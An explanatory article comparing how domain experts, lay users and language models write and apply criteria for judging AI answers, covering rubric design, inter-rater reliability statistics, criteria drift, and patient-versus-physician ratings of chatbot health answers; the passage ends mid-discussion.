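# Expert and lay criteria for judging AI answers, and who should evaluate them

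## What it means to judge an AI answer, and who the judges are

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT about food, illness, law and schoolwork, and the companies that build these systems need to know whether the answers are good. A computer can often check a sum or a piece of code, but most advice has no answer key, so a person has to judge it. That person may be a professional in the field, a user of the service, or a stranger paid to do the work, and these judges may want different things from an answer.

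In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked registered dietitians, and people who had once gone to a dietitian or nutritionist for help, to write down what a good answer to a question about breakfast should do. In the question, a person trying to manage their blood sugar by cutting down on added sugar and refined carbohydrates asks whether a supermarket cinnamon cereal is a good choice. They also want more fibre and have little time in the morning. One dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of both fibre and protein. (The daily value is the reference amount on American food labels.) One former client wanted the answer to give every ingredient in the cereal and all of its nutrition facts.

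Suppose the AI system neatly copies out the label and then suggests another cereal that is just as sweet. This reply passes the client's test but fails the dietitian's. A two-line reply that says no and names a plain wheat cereal within the limits would satisfy the dietitian but not the client. Both judges have read the replies correctly, but they disagree because the client wants to know what the cereal contains and the dietitian cares about what gets eaten.

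Each of those two demands is an evaluation criterion, a written statement of something an answer should or should not do, which a reader can use to check the answer. A set of criteria, often with weights, makes a rubric. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that a rubric's criteria should also be in plain words, stand in a clear relation to one another, divide into separate units, and allow independent readers to reach the same result. Readers can easily agree on whether an answer meets "less than 20% of the daily value" but not on whether it is "easy to follow", though the second criterion may matter more to the person at the breakfast table.

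Rubrics also differ in their level of detail. A holistic rubric produces one overall score, such as seven out of ten for the cereal answer. An analytic rubric scores accuracy and clarity separately. At the most detailed level, which Chen and colleagues call atomic, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer states the amount of added sugar.

### Experts, users and paid strangers

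A domain expert is a person with professional training in the field of the question, such as a registered dietitian or a licensed mathematics teacher. A lay user is a person without that training who uses, or might use, the AI service. Both labels depend on the question, so a tax lawyer who asks about cereal is a lay user.

"Lay" covers people in quite different positions. A patient has a stake in the answer and knows things a professional would have to ask about, such as what the patient can afford and will eat. A student often lacks the knowledge needed to judge an explanation, because the explanation is meant to supply it. A crowd worker, whom an online platform pays to rate answers, may have no need for the service at all. Even a careful and well-educated crowd worker can have no idea whether someone could follow the advice for a week at home. Results from crowd workers are therefore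 weak evidence about patients, and results from patients are weak evidence about students.

The paid workforce has become hard to classify. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take on extra work, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows one worker, Katya, a former journalist and content marketer. She joined a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions for a chatbot, composed ideal answers, and listed in detail what made those answers ideal. The work was close to her own trade, and she set the standard herself, but the project vanished within days. On her next project, she applied other people's standards to a service she did not need, grading strangers' conversations with a chatbot.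 Many of these conversations were apparently from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

### Four jobs under one name

Katya's two projects are two of at least four jobs called evaluation. A person can write criteria, check an answer against criteria someone else wrote, or read two answers and say which they prefer without any criteria. A person can also use the answer, by deciding whether to buy the cereal and then living with the effect on their blood sugar.

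Experts and lay people may differ in how well they do one of these jobs but not the others. The shopper who would never have thought of a 20% limit may easily check it by reading a label. A dietitian may write an excellent list of criteria and then, when comparing two answers, prefer the one that scores worse on it. Anyone may prefer the friendlier answer but not follow its advice.

A study of lawyers gives good evidence that people in the same profession can rank answers differently when they apply criteria than when they state a preference. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers for 30 legal tasks. For each task, a language model had written three outputs, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. From one task to the next, the lawyers alternated between scoring the three outputs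 with a rubric from other legal experts and comparing them in pairs to pick the better one. The researchers pooled the judgments on each task and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the intended order, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Preferences averaged 0.908 and rubric scores 0.150.

The difference is much smaller for individual judgments. Preferences favoured the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pooling the judgments turns a modest edge into a nearly perfect ranking. Part of the preference edge may also be due to length, because the better outputs tended to be longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which output was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the preference advantage over chance was associated with length. This doesn't show that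 the lawyers were biased, since a legal memo may be long because it is thorough, but it does make it harder to say that they were recognising a quality the rubrics had missed. The rubrics also often failed to separate outputs of different quality, which received the same points on roughly three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons. Whatever the cause, the same pool of experts ranked the same kind of work differently depending on which task they were given.

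Writing criteria and applying them are also separate skills, at least for machines. *RubricBench* (2026) tested model judges, which are language models that score answers, under three conditions. The judge either picked the better of two answers directly, wrote its own rubric and applied it, or applied a rubric written by people. The judges' weakness lay largely in knowing what to look for, since they did worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones. Extra computation at the time of judging did not close the gap.

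### Why written criteria now carry more weight

A model judge can now apply a dietitian's list of criteria, once used only by the dietitian and perhaps a few trainees, to as many answers as a company will pay to have scored. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using such judges. Usually the model relies on its own implicit standards of quality, while in the rubric-guided approach it is given explicit criteria. Whoever writes those criteria decides what counts in every answer the judge scores.

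Developers also train models on the scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds that receive higher rewards. When a question has a correct answer, the reward can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this to questions without a single correct answer by calculating the reward from several weighted criteria. An answer that meets criteria worth seven of the ten available points can receive a reward of 0.7. Rewarding only a match is the special case in which one criterion carries all the weight.

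*Autorubric* (2026) measured the effect using 402 prompts, each with an average of about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. Its developers trained a model on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining 81. On those 81, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. This modest gain may be slightly overstated, because the developers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. Still, the training moved the model towards what the experts had written down. Training of this kind gives no credit for meeting a criterion that nobody thought to write.

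This helps explain the market for professional judgment. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, and 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total for written standards.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely two people agree when they judge the same answers, and how consistent one person's judgments are from day to day. Validity is whether those judgments track the quality they are supposed to measure. Two shoppers who both reward the longest answer will agree very well, but may both miss that the recommended cereal is full of sugar. Yang and colleagues note that, with both rubrics and preferences, raters can converge on surface cues that are only loosely connected with quality.

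Validity is the harder of the two to establish because it requires something to compare the ratings with. Researchers often use an expert's verdict, which is reasonable for a sugar threshold but much less so for whether an explanation is clear to a beginner. Scoring lay raters by their agreement with experts assumes that the experts' standard is the one that counts.

Reliability at least has a standard arithmetic. Suppose a dietitian and a shopper each mark ten answers pass or fail on one criterion, with these results:

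| | Shopper: pass | Shopper: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian: pass | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Dietitian: fail | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

They agree on eight answers out of ten, or 80%. But two people who handed out passes and fails at random would also agree sometimes. Each of them passes 60% of the answers, so chance alone would have both pass an answer 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both fail it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52% agreement for no reason at all. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the raters fill:

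kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for agreement below chance. The table below converts three kappa values into raw agreement for the simplest case, in which each rater passes half the answers. It also gives Cohen's labels for these values and the stricter labels McHugh proposed for medical research, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes in detail.

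| Kappa | Agreements out of ten | Cohen's label | McHugh's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 7 | fair | weak |
| 0.8 | 9 | substantial | strong |

At a kappa of 0.4, the raters disagree on three answers in ten, and swapping one rater for the other could easily change which AI system comes out ahead. At 0.8, the choice of rater matters much less. McHugh would place little confidence in any result with a kappa below 0.60, which includes the result for the dietitian and the shopper above. Their ten answers are only enough to illustrate the calculation, since McHugh's rule of thumb is at least 30 comparisons.

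When nearly every answer passes, kappa can be low even if raters usually agree. If two raters each pass nine answers out of ten and disagree on two, they agree 80% of the time, but they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so kappa is −0.11. McHugh cites a real comparison of human and automated inspection of laboratory samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555. Kappa's correction for chance assumes that raters guess, but trained raters may seldom guess, so McHugh advises researchers to calculate both percent agreement and kappa.

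The same statistic can measure validity if one of the two "raters" is a trusted record. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* compares childcare providers' answers to a questionnaire with documents and direct observation. Providers could apparently report their written policies much more accurately than their mealtime practices. Kappa was 0.79 for whether a centre had a written policy on physical activity, but −0.01 for how often staff checked that children were hungry before giving second helpings.

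For scores on a scale, such as one to five, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated, and the rest is rater error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give an invented example in which X-rays measure the spinal movement of six patients. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. They suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, but note that no standard cut-off exists.

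An ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. If a shopper scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a harsher dietitian scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, a version that measures only consistency gives 1, while a version that measures whether the scores match gives 0.77. An average over several raters is also generally more reliable than a single rater's scores, so the ICCs for the two are not comparable. A low ICC can come from careless raters, but Koo and Li point out that it can also reflect too little variety in what they rated. If ten AI answers are all about equally good, a dietitian and a shopper have hardly any real differences to agree about.

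## Interviews in which experts and lay users wrote their own criteria

The dietitian's sugar limit and the client's request for every ingredient come from interviews in which Szymanski and colleagues asked twenty people to write criteria for AI answers. Ten were experts (five registered dietitians and five licensed mathematics teachers), and ten were lay users, five for each field. Each person worked on three questions. For each question, they first wrote criteria from the question alone (before-reading criteria), then added or revised criteria after seeing AI answers to it (after-reading criteria). Five language models went through the same two steps.

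*Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) is a first version of this work, with four lay users per field and one language model. The 2026 version is larger, and some of its counts differ from the earlier ones in ways that adding participants cannot explain.

In *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise*, Szymanski (2025) reports that experts write fact-based, instructional criteria with long-term impact, while lay users put usability and clarity first, with short-term impact. In the 2026 paper, Szymanski and colleagues describe this as a contrast between what information an answer should provide and how it should present that information. The researchers did not follow clients or students over time, so "long-term" is their interpretation of the criteria. The criteria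 people wrote only partly support the contrast between content and presentation.

### Twenty people and six questions

The dietitians had worked for an average of twelve years and the teachers for eight. The lay users in nutrition were former clients of dietitians or nutritionists. Those in mathematics had gone to a tutor or teaching assistant as students and were looking back on algebra as adults. Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, and five had a master's degree or a doctorate. Five of the ten experts had a master's. The study therefore compares people with and without training in a field who have similar general education. A client who finds food labels hard to read, or a pupil who is failing algebra, might write quite different criteria from either group.

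One nutrition question was about the cinnamon cereal. In another, a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, asked which foods to eat more of and which might cause flare-ups. In the third, a 35-year-old man who weighed 230 pounds and went to the gym every day asked which diets would help him lose weight.

The mathematics questions came from imaginary high school students. One student is solving (3x − 2)/4 + 5 = 7/2, has subtracted 5 from both sides, and wants a hint about the fractions without being told the answer. Another has written an incorrect solution to a problem about two cars and wants feedback on it. A third wants to know how, when and why to use the quadratic formula.

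The interviews took place over video and lasted 90 minutes. Participants typically spent ten minutes on a question before seeing any answers, then fifteen minutes reading three answers and adding or revising criteria. The answers came from three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Participants entered their criteria in MAXQDA, a program for analysing interviews, and attached them to the passages where they applied. The researchers varied the order of the questions and shuffled the answers.

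The instructions may have led people to focus on content. The interviewers described criteria as rules or guidelines for the information a person would expect in an answer, and asked questions like "What specific type of information should be included?" A dietitian asked that question would probably not write about formatting first. Lay users heard the same question, so it can't explain a difference between the two groups, but it could help explain why some people wrote nothing about layout at first.

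Three researchers then sorted the criteria. Each labelled the criteria from one or two interviews by subject, and the three then agreed on a common set of labels. They used that set for the remaining interviews, adding labels where needed, and grouped the labels under five themes: accuracy, clarity, format, guidance and tone. They settled differences by discussion and did not report a measure of agreement such as kappa. It is therefore unclear how often two of them would have put the same criterion under the same theme, which matters for several of the boundaries between themes.

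### Different criteria for the same question

For the cereal question, one dietitian set limits as percentages of the daily value, including a minimum of 10% for protein, and another wanted breakfast options with at least 8 grams of protein per serving. The American daily value for protein is 50 grams, so the first dietitian's minimum is 5 grams, and a cereal with 6 grams would meet it but fall short of the second dietitian's. Among the lay users, one asked only that the suggested foods be high in fibre, and another wanted price comparisons between the alternatives. Price is as much a part of an answer's content as protein is, and it may well decide what the shopper buys.

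The other questions produced similar contrasts. The table paraphrases criteria that Szymanski and colleagues give as examples.

| Question | Expert | Lay user | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Crohn's disease | Set a daily fluid goal, in ounces, of half the person's weight in pounds | Explain what Crohn's disease is and what it does | Give clear, actionable advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease |
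| Diets for losing weight | Leave out specific diets such as the ketogenic diet or intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
| Hint for the equation | Offer other approaches, such as looking for a common denominator straight away | Go through the solution from the beginning and show the student where they are | Give guidance without solving the whole problem |
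| Feedback on the two cars | Tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Say if anything is wrong, and ask questions that re-teach it | Use suitable notation and step-by-step calculations |

People without expertise can apply several of the expert criteria. For example, the fluid goal for a 140-pound woman is 70 ounces, or about two litres, and anyone can check whether the answer gives that figure. The model's criterion about harmful diets is harder to apply because the judge has to know which diets are harmful, whereas the dietitian's criterion names them.

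The lay criterion about Crohn's disease shows a problem with asking lay people to stand in for a patient. The woman in the question already has the disease and describes her flare-ups, so she has little need for a definition. The person who wrote the criterion had used online nutrition services and was apparently thinking of what a newcomer would want. The dietitian was also imagining someone else's needs, but could draw on memories of real clients.

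The two-car question is the best case for judging the quality of a criterion, because it has a correct answer. Two cities are 120 miles apart. A car leaves each city at the same moment, one at 40 miles an hour and the other at 60, and the student has to say where they meet. The student writes 40t = 60t, reasoning that the cars end up at the same place, and gets t = 2/3 of an hour. But the cars start from opposite ends, so their distances must add up to 120 miles. The correct equation is 40t + 60t = 120, which gives t = 1.2 hours and a meeting point 48 miles from the slower car's starting point.

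The teacher's criterion in the table concerns only the algebra that follows from the student's equation. Subtracting, as the teacher recommends, gives 20t = 0, which would mean the cars meet before either has moved. An answer could satisfy this criterion without correcting the student's main mistake, so professional training did not guarantee the most useful criterion here. A second teacher, whom Szymanski and colleagues quote in the 2024 version, wanted the answer to explain why the speeds are added together, which addresses that mistake. A lay user wanted the answer to use the time to work out the distance. This is also useful, because the question asks where the cars meet and the student addressed only when.

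### The models' criteria

The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave each a short instruction to write one-sentence statements that a judge could mark true or false. In the second step, they gave each model its own first list and the three answers, and told it to refine the list or add to it.

Most of the criteria the models wrote restate the question. For the shopper who asks for possible substitutes, one criterion is that the answer include potential cereal substitutions, and for the student who asks about the quadratic formula, one is that the answer state the formula correctly. Models produce many such criteria, which will catch an answer that ignores part of the request but would not distinguish a cereal with 15% of the daily value of added sugar from one with 40%.

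Some of the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. One model's criteria called for the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly foods raise blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term. The student with the equation had asked only for hints. A teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criteria called for a breakdown of the next steps. In the 2024 version, the model's criteria called for a balanced assessment that did not overtly favour or disfavour the cereal, while one dietitian wanted the answer to state that the cereal is a bad choice for managing blood sugar.

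In Szymanski and colleagues' first version, the model's criteria included one that the people missed: the hints and language should suit a first-year high school student. In the 2026 counts, too, no teacher or lay user in mathematics wrote a criterion classed as personalisation.

Generalising from these lists to current models would be unwise, because the instruction was deliberately minimal and the models are two years old. It is also unclear when the criteria were generated. Szymanski and colleagues say August 2024, but the two Claude versions they name are dated 22 October 2024. Later tests, such as *RubricRAG* (2026), still found that models write worse rubrics than people do.

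### Counting the criteria

The researchers chose these examples, which may exaggerate the contrast. Szymanski and colleagues also published counts of the criteria under 33 detailed headings, 17 in nutrition and 16 in mathematics. The table below adds up those counts by theme. Each figure is the average number of criteria per person, or per model, over all three questions in a field.

| Group and stage | Accuracy | Guidance | Clarity | Format | Tone | Total |
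|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians, before reading | 9.6 | 12.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| Dietitians, after reading | 7.8 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 25.6 |
| Lay users in nutrition, before | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Lay users in nutrition, after | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Models in nutrition, before | 14.2 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 27.2 |
| Models in nutrition, after | 9.0 | 13.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 23.4 |
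| Teachers, before reading | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| Teachers, after reading | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 17.4 |
| Lay users in mathematics, before | 0.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 13.4 |
| Lay users in mathematics, after | 0.4 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 14.4 |
| Models in mathematics, before | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 25.8 |
| Models in mathematics, after | 6.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 17.6 |

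Each group had five people, so one criterion adds 0.2 to the group's average. The after-reading rows include only criteria people added or revised at that stage, so a lower number doesn't mean anyone dropped an earlier concern. Before reading, the dietitians averaged 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions. Afterwards they averaged 0.6, perhaps because they had already covered the point.

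In nutrition, the before-reading rows partly support the summary. The dietitians wrote no criteria about clarity or format, while the lay users averaged 3.2. However, the lay users averaged 19.2 criteria in total, and five in six of these concerned content, meaning accuracy or guidance. They wrote slightly more criteria than the dietitians about dietary information (5.4 against 5.0) and clearly more about which foods to suggest (3.4 against 2.2).

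In nutrition, the larger differences were in what the criteria covered. The dietitians averaged 1.2 criteria on the safety of diets before reading and 2.0 after, while the lay users wrote none at either stage. Before reading, the dietitians also averaged 2.6 criteria on follow-up questions, and the lay users wrote none. One dietitian wanted the answer to ask how much weight the man hoped to lose and by when, and another criterion called for questions about medications and supplements. Clients already know these things about themselves and may not realise that the advice depends on them.

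The lay users wrote more criteria about presentation before reading, but the dietitians wrote more afterwards. After reading, the dietitians averaged 6.4 criteria on clarity and format out of 25.6 in total, and the lay users averaged 4.0 out of 14.0. The theme labels make this change look somewhat bigger than it was, because the clarity theme in the 2024 version includes dietitians' criteria such as "Remove opinionated text" and "Avoid giving medical advice", which are at least partly professional judgments about what an answer may say.

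The labels are even less helpful in mathematics, where clarity includes "reasoning and justification". The teacher who wanted an explanation of why the speeds are added, for example, seems to have been asking for mathematics rather than better presentation. Before reading, teachers and lay users both averaged 5.6 clarity criteria, by far the most for any theme in either group, though the teachers tended to name the specific step that needed a reason. The five teachers wrote 14 accuracy criteria (an average of 2.8), while the five lay users wrote two (an average of 0.4). Half of the teachers' accuracy criteria were about correct mathematical language.

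Excluding reasons from clarity and format in both fields leaves a rough measure of presentation. The shares are as follows.

| Group | Share on presentation, before reading | Share on presentation, after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 0% | 22% |
| Lay users in nutrition | 13% | 24% |
| Teachers | 7% | 23% |
| Lay users in mathematics | 15% | 25% |

Lay users thought of presentation sooner than experts did, but it was never their main concern. The difference almost disappeared once everyone had seen answers. About four fifths of what these ten people wrote was about other things, so a developer who recruits lay users only to comment on layout would miss most of their criteria.

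These averages come from groups of five, so one participant who writes ten criteria about headings raises a group's average by 2. The study reports no significance tests. The researchers must also have changed what they counted, because the total fell even though they added a person. In 2024, four lay users in nutrition averaged 21 after-reading criteria, or about 84 in total. In 2026, five averaged 14.0, or 70 in total. A gap of 1.4 accuracy criteria is therefore weak evidence. The complete absence of diet safety from the lay lists at both stages is stronger evidence, as is the dietitians' increase from no criteria on clarity and format to thirty-two.

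### Criteria drift

The researchers asked for criteria twice because of an earlier finding about software developers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) tested EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for an AI system's output and turns them into automatic checks. Nine people who built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes to check the work of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their marks.

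Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues used the term "criteria drift" for this change in a person's criteria as they read and grade answers. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough.

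A third participant noticed that some outputs repeated a hashtag such as #Nike, while others dropped the symbol and listed Nike. The instruction had ruled out hashtags, but it was unclear whether the plain name was allowed. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Of two other participants, one wanted Nike left out altogether and the other wanted it included without the symbol. Their written criteria looked the same, and EvalGen gave them the same check, which matched only one person's marks.

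Drift also complicates the idea of a reliable rater. One participant twice marked an output as bad without thinking it was bad, to be consistent with earlier marks. Doing this makes the marks more reliable but less valid, and someone who saw only the marks could not tell that it had happened.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model or instruction changes the outputs. They compare the participants to teachers who update a marking scheme as they discover the class's common errors, and to judges in court, whose standards develop with each case. The comparison is reasonable, but 40 minutes with nine developers is too little to settle the question. Two participants graded some outputs before writing any criteria and still refined their criteria afterwards, which suggests that a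 short warm-up isn't enough to make criteria stable.

In the 2024 version, Szymanski and colleagues report that the dietitians, teachers and lay users rarely changed their initial criteria and instead added new ones. The task may explain why they differed from developers. A developer who rejects half of 100 outputs over one strict rule has a reason to relax it, while someone who reads three answers and doesn't have to pass or fail any of them can keep the rule and add another.

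### Correcting faults and copying features

Many of the new criteria corrected something in the answers. One answer to the man who wanted to lose weight recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so she added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling (alternating days of high and low carbohydrate intake). Another dietitian wanted the answer to call added sugar "high", not "likely high", when it exceeds 20% of the daily value. A teacher wanted the answer to state that 5 is 5/1, and that the student should multiply the top and bottom by 2 to get a common denominator.

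Experts sometimes disagreed about what an answer should include. After reading an answer with a long description of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many real solutions an equation has, one teacher added a criterion that answers should not explain what the discriminant does. Another teacher, who had the same three answers, wanted them to cover what the discriminant implies. Either criterion would be easy to apply, so a company's score would depend on which teacher it hired.

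Lay users also corrected faults. Szymanski and colleagues describe the lay users' additions as mostly about clarity and accessibility, and some were. One former student, for example, wanted the answer to guide the pupil towards the correct solution before revealing the error. But the lay users in nutrition also asked for missing facts, any of which a dietitian could have requested. They wanted a calorie threshold, the number of calories that would keep the man's weight steady, and an explanation of which diets help with losing weight and which with building muscle, since he had said he wanted to do both.

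Other new criteria rewarded features that the answers already had. After reading an answer that opened by saying that the cereal was a poor choice and why, a dietitian required a verdict "right away". Dietitians who had not previously mentioned layout asked for bulleted lists. A teacher who saw an answer affirm the student's correct steps added that answers should do so. Models wrote that the answer should identify the cereal's high sugar content as a problem after one of the answers had done so, whereas a dietitian had required the sugar content before reading anything.

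Szymanski and colleagues call this convergence, because experts, lay users and models all began to write criteria about the answers in front of them. The share of people's criteria that concerned presentation supports this, but in nutrition the models' share fell from 6% to 3%. The models converged with people in drawing on the same answers, but they mostly took facts and advice from those answers.

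Participants probably noticed more than they wrote in their lists. In the 2024 version, Szymanski and colleagues observed that participants could easily say what they liked or disliked in an answer but sometimes struggled to turn that into a criterion.

### Learning or anchoring

Szymanski and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether drift is learning or anchoring, in which the first examples a person sees have too much influence on their judgment. They compare anchoring to overfitting in machine learning, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. If drift is learning, a company should use the later criteria, because reading has improved them, but if it is anchoring, the earlier criteria are safer.

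The paleo criterion fits neither description very well. The dietitian presumably disapproved of the diet before the interview, and reading the answer reminded her to say so, which made her list more complete without changing her standard. Much of the fault-correcting looks like this. It is a good reason to let experts see some answers before they finish their lists, since a list written in ten minutes leaves out whatever the writer took for granted.

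The copied features are harder to judge. A verdict in the first sentence may help a shopper in a hurry, and the dietitian may have realized this by reading an answer that had one. Or she may have asked for it only because she had just seen it, and would have asked for a table if one of the answers had used a table. To find out, researchers would have to show different answers to different dietitians and compare their criteria, but in this study everyone in a field read the same answers. The study also had no group that spent the second fifteen minutes thinking without reading, so some of the new criteria may have come from the extra time to think rather than from the answers.

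*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which teaching experts reviewed criteria that developers had drafted for a chatbot. The criteria became more descriptive during this first review, before the experts saw the chatbot's answers with a model judge's ratings, so discussion and a second look were enough to change them.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to reward dense answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. They also merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. If people like these wrote their criteria after reading a polished answer, they would wrongly include its polish as a sign of quality.

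A much larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), suggests a slower process. It analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can also vote that both are bad. It included only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It also rose among returning voters, so the arrival of harsher newcomers is not the whole explanation. But voters were no harsher immediately after seeing a stronger model, so they were not simply judging each answer against the one before. When voters did choose a winner, the balance of wins between the two models showed no trend in 2024.

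The parallel with the interviews is loose, because the Chatbot Arena votes contain no written criteria and the change there was in how good an answer had to be. Still, the slow rise in that standard looks more like people learning what AI can do than like anchoring on the last thing they read. The rise is also a reason to record when each set of criteria was written. The dietitians and lay users were reacting to answers from 2024. Some of the faults they corrected may be rare now, while other faults have taken their place.

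For models, anchoring is the more likely explanation. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that model judges shifted their ratings towards earlier scores in their instructions, even when the scores were presented as background information. A model that has to write criteria for three answers in its instructions is in a similar position, although the study tested scores, not criteria. If all three answers share an error, the model may well turn it into a requirement.

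The cautious approach is to collect criteria both before and after people read the answers, and to keep the two sets separate. Criteria that an expert writes before reading cannot have been copied from the answers, and the later additions can be examined one by one. Szymanski and colleagues propose a workflow that assigns each group to a fixed stage, but they have not yet tried it.

### Whether the criteria lead to better scores

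Szymanski and colleagues compared the criteria that dietitians and lay users wrote, but they did not score a new set of answers with each list to see which scores came closer to an independent measure of quality. They acknowledge this and leave the test to later work.

The experts' criteria are more specific, which could make them better for judging answers. In *RubricRAG*, model judges told good answers from bad ones better with rubrics that people had written for a particular question than with coarser rubrics. But that experiment compared levels of detail, and a specific criterion can still be wrong. "You divided when you should have subtracted" is among the most specific criteria in the whole study, but an answer that follows it incorrectly leaves the two cars at their starting points.

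## Patients and clinicians scoring the same health answers

Two people who write very different criteria may still give an answer the same score, so researchers have to give experts and lay users the same texts to find out whether they score differently. Medical researchers have done this several times, usually by comparing a chatbot's answers with physicians' answers to the same questions and hiding who wrote which. Most of these studies used versions of ChatGPT from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. They are still good evidence about the raters, because the patients and clinicians read the same answers.

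### Accuracy in answers about bowel disease

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions with those in a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, a group of conditions that includes Crohn's disease. Specialists had written most of the handbook's answers. Three physicians and three patients read both answers to every question, chose the one they preferred, and scored both from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, empathy and overall quality.

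The overall result was close to a tie, with raters preferring ChatGPT's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 choices. Both the physicians and the patients found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The average accuracy scores across all six raters were almost identical, at 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors, but the physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while the patients rated ChatGPT's as more accurate.

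Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to check the facts and that ChatGPT's confident manner persuaded them. This is plausible, but the scale may also have contributed. It defined accuracy as whether an answer explains the issue "scientifically and impartially", and gave explanations of medication and dosage as an example. A patient could reasonably give a high score to a long explanation of dosage, even if a specialist would have corrected the dose. Accuracy and completeness scores for ChatGPT's answers also had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Patients who liked the fuller answers may have given them higher accuracy scores too.

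The evidence for the physicians' side of the disagreement is weaker. Its P value is .02, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in fifty if there were no real difference. Yan and colleagues discounted a P value of .03 on another scale because they had run several tests, and the same caution applies here. The three physicians were also co-authors of the study. Patients could take part only if they had not read the handbook, but the researchers mention no such rule for the physicians, who may have recognised colleagues' answers. The patients' preference is much less likely to be due to chance (P below .001). But the sample in these tests is the 263 questions, so the results indicate what would happen with new questions, not with three new patients. The researchers did not measure agreement within each group, and one enthusiastic patient could account for much of the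 result.

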